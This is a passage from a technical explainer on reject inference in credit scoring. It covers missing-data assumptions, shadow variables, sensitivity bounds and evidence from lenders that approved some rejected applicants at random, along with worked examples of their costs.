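### When an accepted-only model needs no correction

The same argument is good news for some lenders. An accepted-only model needs no correction if outcomes are missing at random and the model's equation has the right form. A logistic scorecard, for example, assumes that

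log[P(*y* = 1 | *x*) / P(*y* = 0 | *x*)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_k x_k.

Selecting applicants on *x* changes how many people with each value of *x* the lender observes, but not the default rate at each value. Accepted applicants therefore follow the same equation as everyone else. A lender that accepts few renters will estimate their default risk less precisely, but has no reason to expect the estimate to be too low.

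The equation can easily have the wrong form, though. Suppose a score has five levels, with default rates of 6%, 8% and 10% at the top three and 20% and 40% at the bottom two. A lender that accepts only the top three levels can fit a straight line to its data perfectly, but the line predicts 12% and 14% for the bottom two, which is far too low. Outcomes are missing at random here, since the score alone decides who gets a loan, yet no check on the accepted cases would reveal the error. If the lender had accepted a few people from the bottom levels, re-weighting could have pulled the line towards their default rates.

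Linear discriminant analysis is also more vulnerable than logistic regression, which estimates the default rate at each *x* directly. Discriminant analysis first estimates how characteristics are distributed among goods and among bads. Refusing people cuts off part of both distributions, so the estimated averages and spreads are wrong even if the data on all applicants met every assumption of the method.

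Whether outcomes are missing at random depends partly on which characteristics the new model includes. Henley demonstrated this with a mail-order company's data, which included the true outcomes of people that an earlier scorecard would have refused. His model used one characteristic, the time since the applicant's last county court judgment. Of all applicants with a judgment in the previous 26 weeks, 23% were good, compared with 45% of those the earlier scorecard accepted. The rates differed because that scorecard had used other characteristics to pick the better risks.

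To isolate this effect, Henley also drew a random subsample with the same acceptance rate at each value of the characteristic. His measure of bias was 0.002 for a model fitted to the random subsample and 0.034 for one fitted to the real accepts. He concluded that a new model should include every characteristic used in the original decisions.

If a lender follows its score exactly, everyone with the same record gets the same decision, so the outcome can't make any further difference and is missing at random. Chen and Åstebro (2005), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach for Reject Inference*, disagree. They argue that a scorecard with good predictive power leaves outcomes missing not at random, because the people it refuses are riskier. But the definition compares applicants with the same characteristics, so a difference in risk between refused and accepted applicants overall doesn't violate it.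 The lender's problem is a lack of overlap. It has no outcomes for the records it refuses, and has to rely on the model's equation to extrapolate from the records it accepts.

### Why the accepts cannot reveal hidden selection

A lender's records cannot determine P(*y* = 1 | *x*, *a* = 0), the default rate among rejected applicants with given characteristics. A missing-at-random model sets this rate equal to the rate among accepted applicants with the same characteristics. Any other value gives a missing-not-at-random model that fits the records equally well, however many accepted applicants there are. If one model fits better in practice, it is because its equations contain further restrictions, so the comparison also tests those restrictions.

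Ehrhardt and colleagues argue that most reject inference methods are empirical and do not state their assumptions formally. They rewrote the common methods as models for missing data, which makes each method's assumptions explicit.

| Method | Assumption about missing outcomes | Effect on an accepted-only logistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy augmentation, Twins | Missing at random | None |
| Extrapolation with a cut-off | Missing at random, and the likeliest label is the true one | Adds bias |
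| Re-weighting | Missing at random, with overlap | Can help if the equation has the wrong form |
| Parcelling | Missing not at random, by a factor the modeler chooses | Depends on the factor |

Ehrhardt and colleagues then tested the methods on simulated data and on real loans from Crédit Agricole Consumer Finance, and found that none was consistently best. They recommend using the classical methods carefully and directing research toward methods based on explicit models.

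### Two kinds of variable that could help

To correct for hidden selection, a modeler needs something that connects the rejects' outcomes to the data. In the Heckman approach, this is the correlation ρ between the two error terms. If the data include more characteristics than the running example, the software will usually find a single best value for ρ, even if no variable affects acceptance alone. That value depends on the assumed shape of the error distribution, so it is not reliable evidence of hidden selection. With normal errors, hidden selection bends the relationship between characteristics and default in a particular way, and the software attributes any bend of that shape to selection. If the true relationship is curved anyway, or the errors are not normal, the estimate of ρ will be wrong.

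An exclusion restriction, which requires a variable that affects acceptance but has no direct effect on default, provides better evidence. For example, if similar applicants happen to get a strict or a lenient loan officer, the lender can check whether the default rate among accepted applicants is higher when the officer accepts more of them. Few lenders have such a variable. Chen and Åstebro, citing two earlier studies, write that empirical work on Heckman's model in credit scoring "shows little promise".

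A *shadow variable* *z* is the reverse of Heckman's excluded variable: it predicts default but has no direct effect on acceptance. Among applicants with the same characteristics and the same outcome, it makes no difference to the lender's decision:

P(*a* = 1 | *x*, *y*, *z*) = P(*a* = 1 | *x*, *y*).

The running example can show how this helps. Suppose the 500 applicants in band B had also answered a yes-or-no question that nobody at the lender looked at. Of the 252 who answered yes, the lender accepted 48 who repaid and 6 who defaulted. Of the 248 who answered no, it accepted 32 who repaid and 14 who defaulted. Let each accepted good represent *u* good applicants, and each accepted bad represent *v* bad ones. If the answer played no part in acceptance, *u* and *v* are the same in both groups, so

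48*u* + 6*v* = 252
32*u* + 14*v* = 248.

The only solution is *u* = 4.25 and *v* = 8. The 20 defaults observed in band B therefore represent 160 applicants, or 32%, which is the true rate.

This works only because the answer predicts default. Suppose instead that 250 people gave each answer, and that in both groups the lender accepted 40 who repaid and 10 who defaulted. Both equations would then be 40*u* + 10*v* = 250. The true values would satisfy this equation, but so would *u* = *v* = 5, the values implied by missing at random. If the groups differed only slightly, the equations would have a single solution, but a few more or fewer defaults could change it greatly.

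### A bank with no usable shadow variable

Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, shows how badly this can go in practice. He reproduced almost exactly the results of a study he had published with two colleagues in 2013, then re-examined it. A German bank had recorded 9,780 consumer credit applications and used a scorecard with 13 characteristics. It accepted 4,000 of the applications, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted.

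The 2013 study had used months at the current address as its shadow variable because it was the characteristic least related to acceptance (*p* = 0.939). Nobody had checked whether it predicted default. Bücker found that adding it to a model of repayment among accepted applicants gave a chi-square statistic of 0.33, far below the conventional standard of 10. A variable with no relation to repayment would typically give about 0.45.

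The study's main result is an estimate of how strongly the bank favoured good risks over bad ones with the same recorded characteristics. A good risk's odds of acceptance were estimated at 939 times a bad risk's, but Bücker's 95% set for this number runs from 1.6 to about 630,000. The bank's staff might have been barely able to tell good risks from bad beyond the recorded characteristics, or they might have been almost infallible. The 99% set has no lower limit. Bücker does not claim that these sets have exactly the stated coverage. He relies more on the shape of the likelihood, which flattens out instead of ruling out extreme values.

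None of the other 12 characteristics would have been a good replacement. In all, four characteristics passed the test for having no direct effect on acceptance, but their relevance was at most 3.0. Only the credit bureau score, at 16.8, met the standard of 10 for relevance, but it was also among the three characteristics that most strongly influenced acceptance.

Bücker repeated the exercise with Lending Club's 2014 data, which cover 1,839,397 applications and 223,102 funded loans, 41,161 of which defaulted. None of the six available characteristics passed the test for having no direct effect on acceptance. The credit score was the best predictor of default, but it influenced acceptance about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment. Lending Club in effect refused everyone with a score below 662. A model with a single straight-line term for the score cannot represent this cutoff,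 and makes the score's influence on acceptance look only about as strong as its relation to repayment.

The German bank's data also have too little overlap between accepted and rejected applicants. The bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers who applied, but only 6.5% of new ones. Any method that weights accepts to represent rejects must therefore give a few new customers very large weights, with one accepted applicant standing for as many as 307. The 4,000 weighted accepts give about as much precision as 342 equally weighted cases, or 154 if the weights also allow for the hidden selection that the 2013 study estimated.

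If the analyst leaves out the new customers, the largest weight falls to 50 and the effective sample size is about 1,950. But that removes 3,872 people from the analysis. The bank refused most of them, and reject inference is meant to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid.

### Why a good selector leaves no shadow variable

Bücker argues that this failure was no accident. If a lender selects applicants with a score designed to predict default, a useful shadow variable is hard to find among the characteristics in that score. His proof, stated informally, has four steps:

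1. The characteristics affect the lender's decision only through the score, and a better score always brings a better chance of acceptance.
2. Suppose a characteristic meets the exclusion requirement for a shadow variable. Changing it, with the other characteristics and the outcome held fixed, then has no effect on the chance of acceptance.
3. It must have no effect on the score either, because a change in the score would change the chance of acceptance.
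4. The score is the best predictor of default that the lender's type of model can produce. If the best predictor ignores the characteristic, then the characteristic does not improve prediction in that type of model.

So a characteristic that helps the lender's type of model to predict default cannot be a shadow variable.

The conditions are strict. The lender and the analyst must be interested in the same outcome in the same population, and any randomness in the decision must be unrelated to the applicant. Taken literally, the condition on randomness means that staff know nothing about default beyond the recorded characteristics. Outcomes are then missing at random given those characteristics, so the analyst does not need a shadow variable. But the reasoning still works when staff have private information, provided it is unrelated to the characteristics among applicants with the same outcome.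 A hard cut-off also departs from step 1, because most small changes in a score do not alter the decision. A characteristic still fails the exclusion requirement, however, if it moves some applicants across the cut-off.

Bücker's conditions also suggest where to look for a shadow variable. One may exist if the lender predicted default within a year but the analyst cares about three years, or if the lender built its score on a different population. One may also exist if a characteristic predicts default in a way that the scorecard cannot express. For example, a straight-line term will miss the pattern if both very low and very high values are risky. In a simulation of this kind, Bücker found that the square of a characteristic predicted the outcome well and had almost no effect on selection. Staff overrides do not help, because they give characteristics another way to affect acceptance.

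A characteristic that the score uses only partly is no better than one it uses fully. Bücker gradually reduced how much of a characteristic's effect a simulated scorecard could use, and compared how much the characteristic helped to predict the outcome with how much it helped to predict acceptance. The ratio stayed near 1.3 until the scorecard could use none of the effect, when it jumped to 285.

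These results are discouraging for anyone evaluating a machine-learned selector. Gradient boosting can capture thresholds, curves and combinations of characteristics that a table of points misses, so it leaves fewer predictive patterns unused. When Bücker let his simulated selector represent the full relationship, the candidate variable predicted selection exactly as well as it predicted the outcome. No real model is optimal, and one trained on past accepts has learned from a different population from the one that applies. But to exploit such a gap, an analyst would have to work out, without the rejects' outcomes, which predictive patterns the model had missed. A variable that the model never received would be a safer candidate, if the analyst could also be confident that it played no other part in the decision.

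### Ranges instead of single estimates

Without these assumptions, a lender can still work out a range. The default rate for all applicants is

P(*y* = 1) = P(*a* = 1) × P(*y* = 1 | *a* = 1) + P(*a* = 0) × P(*y* = 1 | *a* = 0).

In the running example, this is 0.065 plus 0.45 times the unknown default rate among the rejects, which gives the range of 6.5% to 51.5% from the previous section. The width of the range, 45 percentage points, is the share of applicants the lender refused. Ten times as many applicants with the same refusal rate would give the same range. The range is 9% to 19% for band A and 4% to 84% for band B. These ranges overlap, so without further assumptions the lender can't be sure that band B is riskier.

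Chen and Åstebro turn such a range into a single estimate in *Bound and Collapse Bayesian Reject Inference for Credit Scoring*. Their method finds the extremes and takes their weighted average, with weights that depend on an assumed probability for the missing outcomes. In band B, assuming that 35% of the rejects are bad gives 0.35 × 84% + 0.65 × 4% = 32%, which is correct. Assuming 20% gives 20%, the same as the estimate from accepted cases alone. They report that the method classified applicants better than traditional methods when outcomes were missing not at random. How well it works for a given lender depends on the assumed probability.

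The same is true of their maximum likelihood method, which resembles fuzzy augmentation but takes the good and bad proportions for each reject partly from outside the accepted sample. They tested it on surveys of US small businesses and found it the most efficient of five methods. But they had built the original scorecard on the complete 1993 survey, including businesses they later treated as rejects, so their outside information was probably better than a real lender's.

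A more cautious approach keeps the range but limits how much the rejects can differ from the accepts. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) does this with a number Γ. Among people with the same characteristics, the odds of default for cases with hidden outcomes must be between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds for observed cases. For example, 20% of accepts in band B default, so their odds are 0.25. With Γ = 2, the rejects' odds must be between 0.125 and 0.5, which means that between 11% and 33% of them would default. The table gives the resulting default rates for each band as a whole.

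| Limit on hidden selection | Band A | Band B | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1 (missing at random) | 10% | 20% | 15.0% |
| Γ = 2 | 9.5% to 10.8% | 12.9% to 30.7% | 11.2% to 20.7% |
| Γ = 3 | 9.4% to 11.5% | 10.2% to 38.3% | 9.8% to 24.9% |
| No limit | 9% to 19% | 4% to 84% | 6.5% to 51.5% |
| True rates | 11% | 32% | 21.5% |

With Γ = 2, the ranges for the two bands don't overlap, so the lender can conclude that band B is riskier. But this limit is slightly too tight, and the true rates fall outside all three ranges. In this example, Γ would have to be at least 2.25 for the ranges to contain the true rates. The lender cannot estimate that number from its accepted cases, so it has to choose Γ from what it knows about its own decisions or from outcomes it has obtained elsewhere.

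Bücker applies a similar limit to the weights in the German bank's scorecard. He assumes that, among existing customers with the same characteristics, the bank was at most 1.65 times as likely to accept a good risk as a bad one. In band B of the running example, the ratio is 1.88. The table shows five of the nine weights that were statistically significant in the accepted-only model. A negative weight means the characteristic predicts worse repayment.

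| Characteristic | Accepted-only weight | Range under the limit | 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest credit bureau class | −4.05 | −5.31 to −2.78 | −6.88 to −1.70 |
| Self-employed | −2.28 | −3.83 to −0.68 | −5.19 to 0.70 |
| Salaried employee | −1.21 | −2.18 to −0.19 | −3.36 to 0.83 |
| Credit bureau classes F to J | −0.83 | −1.75 to 0.12 | −2.42 to 0.65 |
| Age | −0.03 | −0.08 to 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.07 |

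Five of the nine weights keep their sign throughout the range. After allowing for sampling error, only the weight for the lowest credit bureau class keeps its sign. Three of the nine are no longer clearly different from zero even if there is no hidden selection. Their estimates do not change, but the standard errors rise by up to 87% because the bank knows less about all its applicants than about those it accepted. Bücker warns that he has not verified the coverage of these confidence ranges on the bank's data.

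Mansouri uses Γ to study a model's worst errors, measured by *conditional value-at-risk*. Here, that is the average squared error among the 5% of applicants whose outcomes the model predicts least accurately. Mansouri calculates the full range that Γ allows, then widens it for sampling error. If the top of the range is below a lender's limit, the range can certify that the model meets that limit in every case that Γ permits. If one model's range lies entirely below another's, the first model has the smaller worst errors. More data reduces only the widening from sampling error. In a simulation that used the worst 25% of cases, going from 1,000 to 100,000 cases reduced the range's average width from 0.614 to 0.147, but the 0.095 due to missing outcomes did not shrink.

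The certificates also require overlap, which Lending Club's 2012 data lack. Of 390,644 applications, 180,903 had a credit score below 660, and none of these was funded. Mansouri had to extend a regression from the funded loans to people unlike any borrower, so the estimates for all applicants depend on that regression. Even with Γ = 1, using these estimates changes the choice of model. A logistic regression that gave defaults extra weight had the smallest worst error among accepted applicants, at 0.661. Across all applicants, its estimated worst error was 0.813, compared with 0.733 for gradient boosting.

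To test this against known answers, Mansouri took loans that had already been repaid or defaulted and hid about 55% of the outcomes, in a way that depended on the outcome and corresponded to Γ = 3. Mansouri repeated this 20 times, comparing three models in pairs each time. With the correct Γ, the ranges ranked 37 of the 60 pairs correctly and left the other 23 undecided. With Γ = 1, every comparison produced a winner, but 16 of the 120 rankings across two versions of the test were wrong.

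Mansouri then revealed some of the hidden outcomes, starting with those that would narrow the range most. Revealing about 16% of them removed 61% of the uncertainty that the missing outcomes had caused, whereas revealing the same number at random removed 16%. These loans had all been made, so their outcomes already existed. A refused applicant has no repayment record to reveal, so a lender that wants one has to approve the loan.

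## Evidence from lenders that approved applicants they would normally reject

A few lenders have approved applicants they would normally reject and recorded whether they repaid. Only such data can show whether reject inference works, because a test must compare the outcomes a method assigns to rejected applicants with their actual outcomes. One lender accepted almost everyone for a time, and others chose whom to approve partly at random.

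### Tests without the rejects' outcomes

*Reject inference in application scorecards* (Nguyen, 2016) compared four methods on data from a large French consumer finance bank. In 2013 the bank's score rejected 142,571 of 198,587 applicants. Nguyen had application data for both groups but repayment records only for the accepted applicants, and France has no credit bureau that could have supplied the rest.

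About 5% of the accepted applicants defaulted. For accepted and rejected applicants together, the estimated default rate was 1% with a Heckman model, 10% with re-weighting, 11% with parcelling and 43% with fuzzy augmentation. As Nguyen describes them, parcelling and fuzzy augmentation start from the same predicted probabilities and should give almost the same rate, so the two calculations must have differed in some other way. Nguyen judged the results by an industry rule of thumb that the odds of repayment should be two to four times as high among accepted applicants as among rejected ones. Re-weighting and parcelling met this rule, but applying it means assuming much of what reject inference is supposed to find out.

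Nguyen then tested the scorecards on 35,726 later loans, all to accepted applicants, using the Gini coefficient (twice the AUC minus 1). The accepted-only model, parcelling and fuzzy augmentation each scored 39%, and re-weighting scored 38%. Parcelling had lowered the development result from 46% to 38% because it added rejects with randomly drawn labels, which are hard to predict. This changed the gap between development and test results from 7 points to −1. Nguyen concluded from the smaller gap that reject inference reduces overfitting, even though the test result had not improved.

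*AI-BAAM* (2025), a paper on scoring small Malaysian businesses from their bank statements, applies a model fitted to approved businesses to the rejected ones. It finds that none of the rejected businesses scores as low-risk, and treats this as support for using the scorecard on new kinds of applicant. The result shows that the model's scores are consistent with the lender's past decisions, but both could be wrong about the same businesses.

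Lending Club's public data also lack outcomes for rejected applicants, and Mansouri notes that the company recorded some characteristics differently for rejected and accepted applicants. The amount on a rejected application is what the person asked for, while the amount on an issued loan may be lower because the credit department reduced it.

### A lender that accepted almost everyone

Crook and Banasik had a much better sample of 12,208 people in Great Britain who applied for a credit product in 1997, almost all of whom got it. According to Banasik and Crook, the lender occasionally bore the cost of accepting applicants who were poor credit risks to get data that needed no reject inference. It had turned some people away when they first asked about the product, but Crook and Banasik believe there were very few of them.

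The lender also recorded whether it would normally have accepted each applicant based on its scorecard. It would have accepted about two-thirds. An account counted as bad if the lender transferred it for debt recovery within 12 months. This happened with 35% of all applicants and nearly 30% of those the lender would normally have accepted.

Crook and Banasik fitted three logistic models using all 46 available variables. The first used only applicants the lender would normally have accepted, the second used the same applicants, weighted to represent all applicants, and the third used all applicants with their real outcomes. They then tested the models on applicants they had held back.

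| Model | AUC on would-be accepts | AUC on all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted-only | 0.7932 | 0.7818 |
| Re-weighted | 0.7875 | 0.7765 |
| Fitted to everyone | – | 0.7837 |

The model trained only on accepted applicants had an AUC of 0.7818, which means it correctly ranks about 782 of every 1,000 pairs of one good and one bad applicant. Training on every reject's true outcome as well would have corrected only about two more pairs in 1,000, and re-weighting made the ranking slightly worse. Testing the model only on accepted applicants overstated its performance by 11 pairs in 1,000, about six times the loss from training without the rejects' outcomes.

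The error was also larger for yes-or-no decisions. With a cut-off chosen on the training data, the accepted-only model classified 76.2% of accepted applicants correctly, but only 70.8% of all applicants.

Hand and Adams had found the opposite error in ranking, with lower AUCs among accepted applicants than among all applicants. A lender therefore can't correct a test on accepted applicants by assuming it is always too optimistic or always too pessimistic.

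There are two reasons to expect little gain from reject inference in these data. First, many accepted applicants defaulted, so a model fitted to them had plenty of defaults to learn from. Second, the lender decided entirely by score, without overrides, and almost all the variables in that score were available for the new models. The rejects' outcomes were therefore close to missing at random, in which case their applications should, in theory, add little.

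### The same applicants with stricter cut-offs

Crook and Banasik created an acceptance rule to see what happens when a lender is more selective. They fitted a model to the 2,540 Scottish applicants, used it to rank the 9,668 from England and Wales, and divided these into five equal bands so that they could treat the top 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% as accepted. They gave the ranking model and the new scorecards partly different variables, to imitate how information changes from one scorecard to the next.

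| Share accepted | Bads among accepts | Accepted-only model, AUC on accepts | Accepted-only model, AUC on everyone | Re-weighted model, AUC on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.8% | 0.865 | 0.782 | 0.737 |
| 40% | 15.1% | 0.825 | 0.793 | 0.710 |
| 60% | 21.6% | 0.818 | 0.801 | 0.792 |
| 80% | 28.0% | 0.811 | 0.804 | 0.804 |
| 100% | 33.4% | 0.805 | 0.805 | – |

When only the top 20% of applicants are accepted, a model trained on them has an AUC on all applicants 0.023 lower than a model trained on everyone. Some of this loss comes from training on fewer people (1,289 instead of 6,446) rather than from selection. The error from testing only on accepted applicants is 0.083, again several times larger than the loss from training on them.

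A more flexible model can lose more from being fitted only to accepted applicants. Crook and Banasik repeated the exercise with a separate yes-or-no variable for each category of each characteristic, which gave the model many more weights to estimate. The strictest sample had only 139 bads, and the model fitted to it had an AUC of 0.737 on everyone, compared with 0.807 for the model fitted to all applicants. Their conclusion that there is little to gain therefore fits their simpler model better.

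Re-weighting did the most harm at the strictest cut-offs, where a lender would most want help. Banasik and Crook use the 20% sample to explain why. Their acceptance model classified 1,122 of the 1,289 accepts correctly, which left 167 to represent 5,157 rejects. In the group with the lowest estimated chance of acceptance, 37 accepts represented 4,641 people. Only 17 of the 167 accepts (10%) went bad, about the same rate as the other accepts, compared with 39% of the rejects. Giving the 167 more weight therefore made the estimates less stable without showing the model what bad applicants looked like.

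Banasik and Crook also tried the bivariate probit model, which is meant to correct for unrecorded reasons behind acceptance. At the 20% cut-off, its AUC was 0.7844, against 0.7842 for an ordinary probit. The estimated correlation between the two error terms was −0.03, and it was not statistically significant at any cut-off. Combining the probit correction with re-weighting reduced the AUC to 0.750. These results give little evidence about lenders whose staff know things that are not in the records, because an artificial rule made the decisions in this test.

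Extrapolation made almost no difference. At the 20% cut-off, a scorecard built with it classified 69.8% of applicants correctly, compared with 70.2% for the accepted-only model. Crook and Banasik call the method "both useless and harmless". They mention an earlier test by Meester in which extrapolation slightly worsened the model for one credit product and improved it for another.

Knowing the overall share of bads would have helped. The accepted-only model's cut-off was based on a group in which 11% went bad, but 33% of all applicants did. Using the correct share to choose the cut-off, without changing the model's weights, raised correct classifications from 70.2% to 72.6%. Fitting a model to everyone's outcomes raised them to 73.7%. A lender could thus get about two-thirds of the possible gain by estimating the overall share of bads, which requires only a fairly small random sample.

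### A lender that approved some applicants at random

Kozodoi and colleagues used data from Monedo, an online lender of small consumer loans in Spain. The data cover 2013 to 2019 and contain 39,579 applicants whom Monedo accepted with its scorecard, 18,047 whom it rejected, and 1,967 whom it accepted at random without scoring them. The random group represents everyone who applied, not just those the scorecard would have rejected. They counted a loan as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three consecutive months.

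The default rate was 39% among ordinary accepts and 66% in the random group. The three groups cannot be parts of a single, complete stream of applicants, because even if every recorded reject had defaulted, the default rate for accepts and rejects together would be only 58%. Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If 66% of all applicants would have defaulted, those acceptance rates imply a default rate of 73% to 84% among rejects.

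Kozodoi and colleagues used the random group to test scorecards on people like those who apply. The table shows some of their results. The last column is the share of bads among the applicants each scorecard would accept, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| Training method | AUC | Bads among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted-only | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count every reject as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
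| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Extrapolation with a cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Re-weighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Kozodoi and colleagues developed bias-aware self-learning from the staged labelling they proposed in 2019. Compared with ignoring the rejects, it would avoid about 18 bad loans in every 1,000. Re-weighting would avoid about four, and several methods did worse than ignoring the rejects. The averages come from 100 trials that all used the same 1,967 people, so the small standard errors don't measure how much the results might change with different applicants.

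The method's largest single improvement in the share of bads came from removing the rejects that were most and least like the accepts. In simulations, labelling every reject made the training data look more like the full population, but wrong labels made the scorecard less accurate than when only a small, selected group was labelled. The simulations also suggest that the gain is greatest for lenders that accept few applicants. On Monedo's data, the gain was larger with more than 2,000 characteristics than with the handful in a traditional scorecard.

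### Evaluating a scorecard with assumed outcomes

Kozodoi and colleagues found a larger benefit in estimating how well a scorecard would perform. Their method, *Bayesian evaluation*, adds rejects to the test data and gives them provisional outcomes:

1. Collect accepts with known outcomes and rejects without them, from the same period and in the proportions in which they apply.
2. Give each reject a prior probability of default. Kozodoi and colleagues take it from the score the lender used for its original decision, or from rescoring the reject with an earlier scorecard.
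3. Label each reject good or bad at random, using that probability.
4. Calculate the chosen measure, such as AUC or the default rate among the people the new scorecard would accept, on accepts and rejects together.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random labels and average the results. Stop when another round barely changes the average, or after a set number of rounds.

The method averages the result over many possible sets of outcomes, all drawn from the same assumption about the rejects. Despite its name, it never updates the prior, whether from the new scorecard's performance or from new repayment records.

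In the running example, the true overall default rate is 21.5%, and the true AUC for ranking people by band is 0.66. Testing on accepted applicants alone gives 11.8% and 0.57. Bayesian evaluation, with a prior taken from the accepted-only model, gives 15.0% and about 0.60. These estimates are closer because the test includes the right mix of people, but they are still wrong because the prior is too optimistic. With the correct prior for each band, the method would give the correct results.

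On Monedo's data, testing on accepts gave AUC estimates with a root mean squared error of 0.123 against the random group. Bayesian evaluation reduced this error to 0.011. For the share of bads among those accepted, Bayesian evaluation reduced the error from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3, while re-weighting the test data reduced it only to 3.2.

The method did less well in simulation, where it cut the typical error in that share from 20 percentage points to 9. It still beat testing on accepts when Kozodoi and colleagues deliberately made the prior much worse. But a lender without a random sample can't check its own prior. If the prior comes from the scorecard being tested, the random labels will agree with that scorecard's predictions on average, so the scorecard will look well calibrated among the rejects even if it isn't.

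Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that using Bayesian evaluation to choose an acceptance rate would improve profit by about 8%. They calculated this from assumed loan terms, partly based on US statistics, rather than from profits observed at Monedo. The assumed average loan was $375, with average interest of 17.33%. If the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes, they estimate a gain of $29.27 per loan from Bayesian evaluation, compared with $2.97 from their training method.

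The 8% appears to be a share of the money lent, not of existing profit. The extra $29.27 is 7.8% of the average $375 loan, but it would more than triple the profit on a loan with a 24% chance of default, which earns only about $12 on average under the paper's assumptions. The paper also reports a maximum gain of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, which would be only $21 on the average loan, so the size of the benefit is unclear. It is plausible that evaluation matters more than training here, because with profits this small, a lender that underestimates defaults can easily accept so many people that it loses money.

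### Second chances in South Africa

*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes an experiment by a South African lender whose managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. The lender made four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%, and about 20% of its new borrowers usually defaulted.

In late 2004, staff at eight branches divided first-time applicants into three groups. They approved 1,405 as usual and ruled out 705 for reasons such as suspected fraud, too much existing debt or a very poor credit history. The remaining 787 were marginal rejects. A computer randomly selected 325 of them for staff to approve, with a 50% chance of selection for people with better credit scores and a 25% chance for the others.

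Staff didn't have to obey, and their pay depended partly on how well loans performed. They made loans to 172 of the 325, or 53%. By May 2005, 71.5% of these borrowers had repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of those approved in the usual way. The average profit, after allowing for staff time, was 201 rand (about $32) on a marginal loan and 284 rand ($45) on an ordinary one. The difference was not statistically significant, and Karlan and Zinman did not adjust the profits for risk.

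The lender had evidently been refusing some profitable customers, and its score was a poor guide to which ones. Among the marginal borrowers, 75.3% of those with low credit scores repaid, compared with 67.8% of those with high scores, though each group had fewer than 90 people.

The 71.5% does not apply to rejects in general, because staff chose which of the computer's 325 selections to accept, and the 172 they accepted may have been the safest. The experiment also gives no repayment evidence about the 705 people whom staff had ruled out, because they had no chance of being selected. To estimate the default rate for all its rejects, a lender has to give each of them some chance of approval and prevent staff from overruling the random selection.

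### What a random sample would cost

The example lender rejected 450 people, 150 of whom would have defaulted. Suppose it approves a random 10% of them. It makes 45 extra loans and can expect 15 defaults. It then applies the default rate among the 45 to all 450 rejects and adds the 65 defaults it has already observed among its accepts:

estimated overall default rate = (65 + 450 × defaults among the 45 / 45) / 1,000.

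If 15 of the 45 default, the estimate equals the true figure of 21.5%. The number of defaults will vary by chance, but the estimate is right on average, without any assumption about why staff refused people. Its standard error is about 3 percentage points, after adjusting for the 45 being drawn from a group of only 450, so the 95% margin is about 6 points either way. That is far narrower than the 45-point range the lender had before the trial.

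A margin of 3 points would require about 135 loans, three times as many. Large lenders have an advantage because precision depends mostly on the number of loans, not the share of rejects approved. A bank with 100 times as many applicants could approve 1% of its rejects, or 450 people, and get a margin of about 2 points.

To estimate what the information cost, suppose that a repaid loan earns $100 and a default loses $300. The trial would lose 15 × $300 − 30 × $100 = $1,500. Suppose the lender is also deciding whether to accept all 400 rejects in band B. It would earn $8,000 if 80 of them defaulted, as the accepted-only model predicts, but would lose $16,000 with the actual 140 defaults.

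About 40 of the trial's 45 loans would go to people from band B. At these prices, the lender breaks even if 10 of those 40 people (25%) default. The expected number of defaults is 14, and almost nine times out of ten there would be more than 10. The trial would therefore usually give the lender reason not to make the change.

### Choosing whom to sample

The lender can reduce the cost by varying the approval rate by score. Suppose a finer score splits band B's rejects into an upper half, of whom 25% would default, and a lower half, of whom 45% would. The lender could approve more of the upper half, because they are safer and because it is more likely to lend to applicants like them in future.

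| Rejects | Number | Loans at an even 10% | Loans under the uneven plan | Expected defaults under the uneven plan | Weight under the uneven plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band A | 50 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Band B, upper half | 200 | 20 | 30 | 7.5 | 6.67 |
| Band B, lower half | 200 | 20 | 10 | 4.5 | 20 |
| All | 450 | 45 | 45 | 13 | |

The uneven plan includes too many safe applicants, so the lender can't simply use the raw default rate. Applying 13/45 to all the rejects would give an overall rate of 19.5%. Instead, the lender divides each outcome, *y*, by that person's chance of approval, *p*:

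estimated bads among rejects = sum of *y*/*p* over the randomly approved applicants.

A default in the lower half of band B counts as 20 because the lender approved one person in 20. The weighted total is 1 × 10 + 7.5 × 6.67 + 4.5 × 20 = 150, which again gives 21.5%. The arithmetic is the same as in re-weighting, but the lender set the approval probabilities itself, so it doesn't have to estimate them from past decisions.

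With two fewer defaults, the trial loses $700 instead of $1,500. The margin for the default rate in the upper half of band B falls from about 18 points to 14. But the overall estimate becomes less precise, with a margin of about 7 points, because only 10 people now represent the 200 riskiest applicants. Fixing the number of loans in each group without changing the approval rates reduces the overall margin only slightly in this example, from 5.9 points to 5.7.

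A sample of 45 is too small to fit a new scorecard, but a lender can use it to correct its estimate of the overall default rate, help set a cut-off and check a prior for Bayesian evaluation. The lender has to wait for the outcomes, which takes a year under Crook and Banasik's definition of "bad". It also has to repeat the sample when its applicants or the economy change.

### Who bears the loss

The lender loses the unpaid money, but defaulting also hurts the borrower. The lender in Karlan and Zinman's study reported missed payments to credit bureaus, used collection agents and court summonses, and took money from borrowers' wages. In the running example, about 15 of the 45 people approved would default on loans that the lender's system had marked for rejection. The other 30 would repay, and would have been wrongly refused without the trial.

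In South Africa, the offer of a loan seems to have helped on average. Karlan and Zinman's survey firm interviewed 626 of the 787 marginal applicants' households 6 to 12 months later. Applicants the computer had selected for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job and about 6 points less likely to live in a household that had recently gone hungry. Their credit scores one and two years after the experiment were no worse than those of applicants it had not selected. But they scored worse on a combined measure of depression and stress, mainly among women. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports that men had fewer symptoms of depression even though they felt more stress. These averages do not rule out serious harm to people who defaulted.

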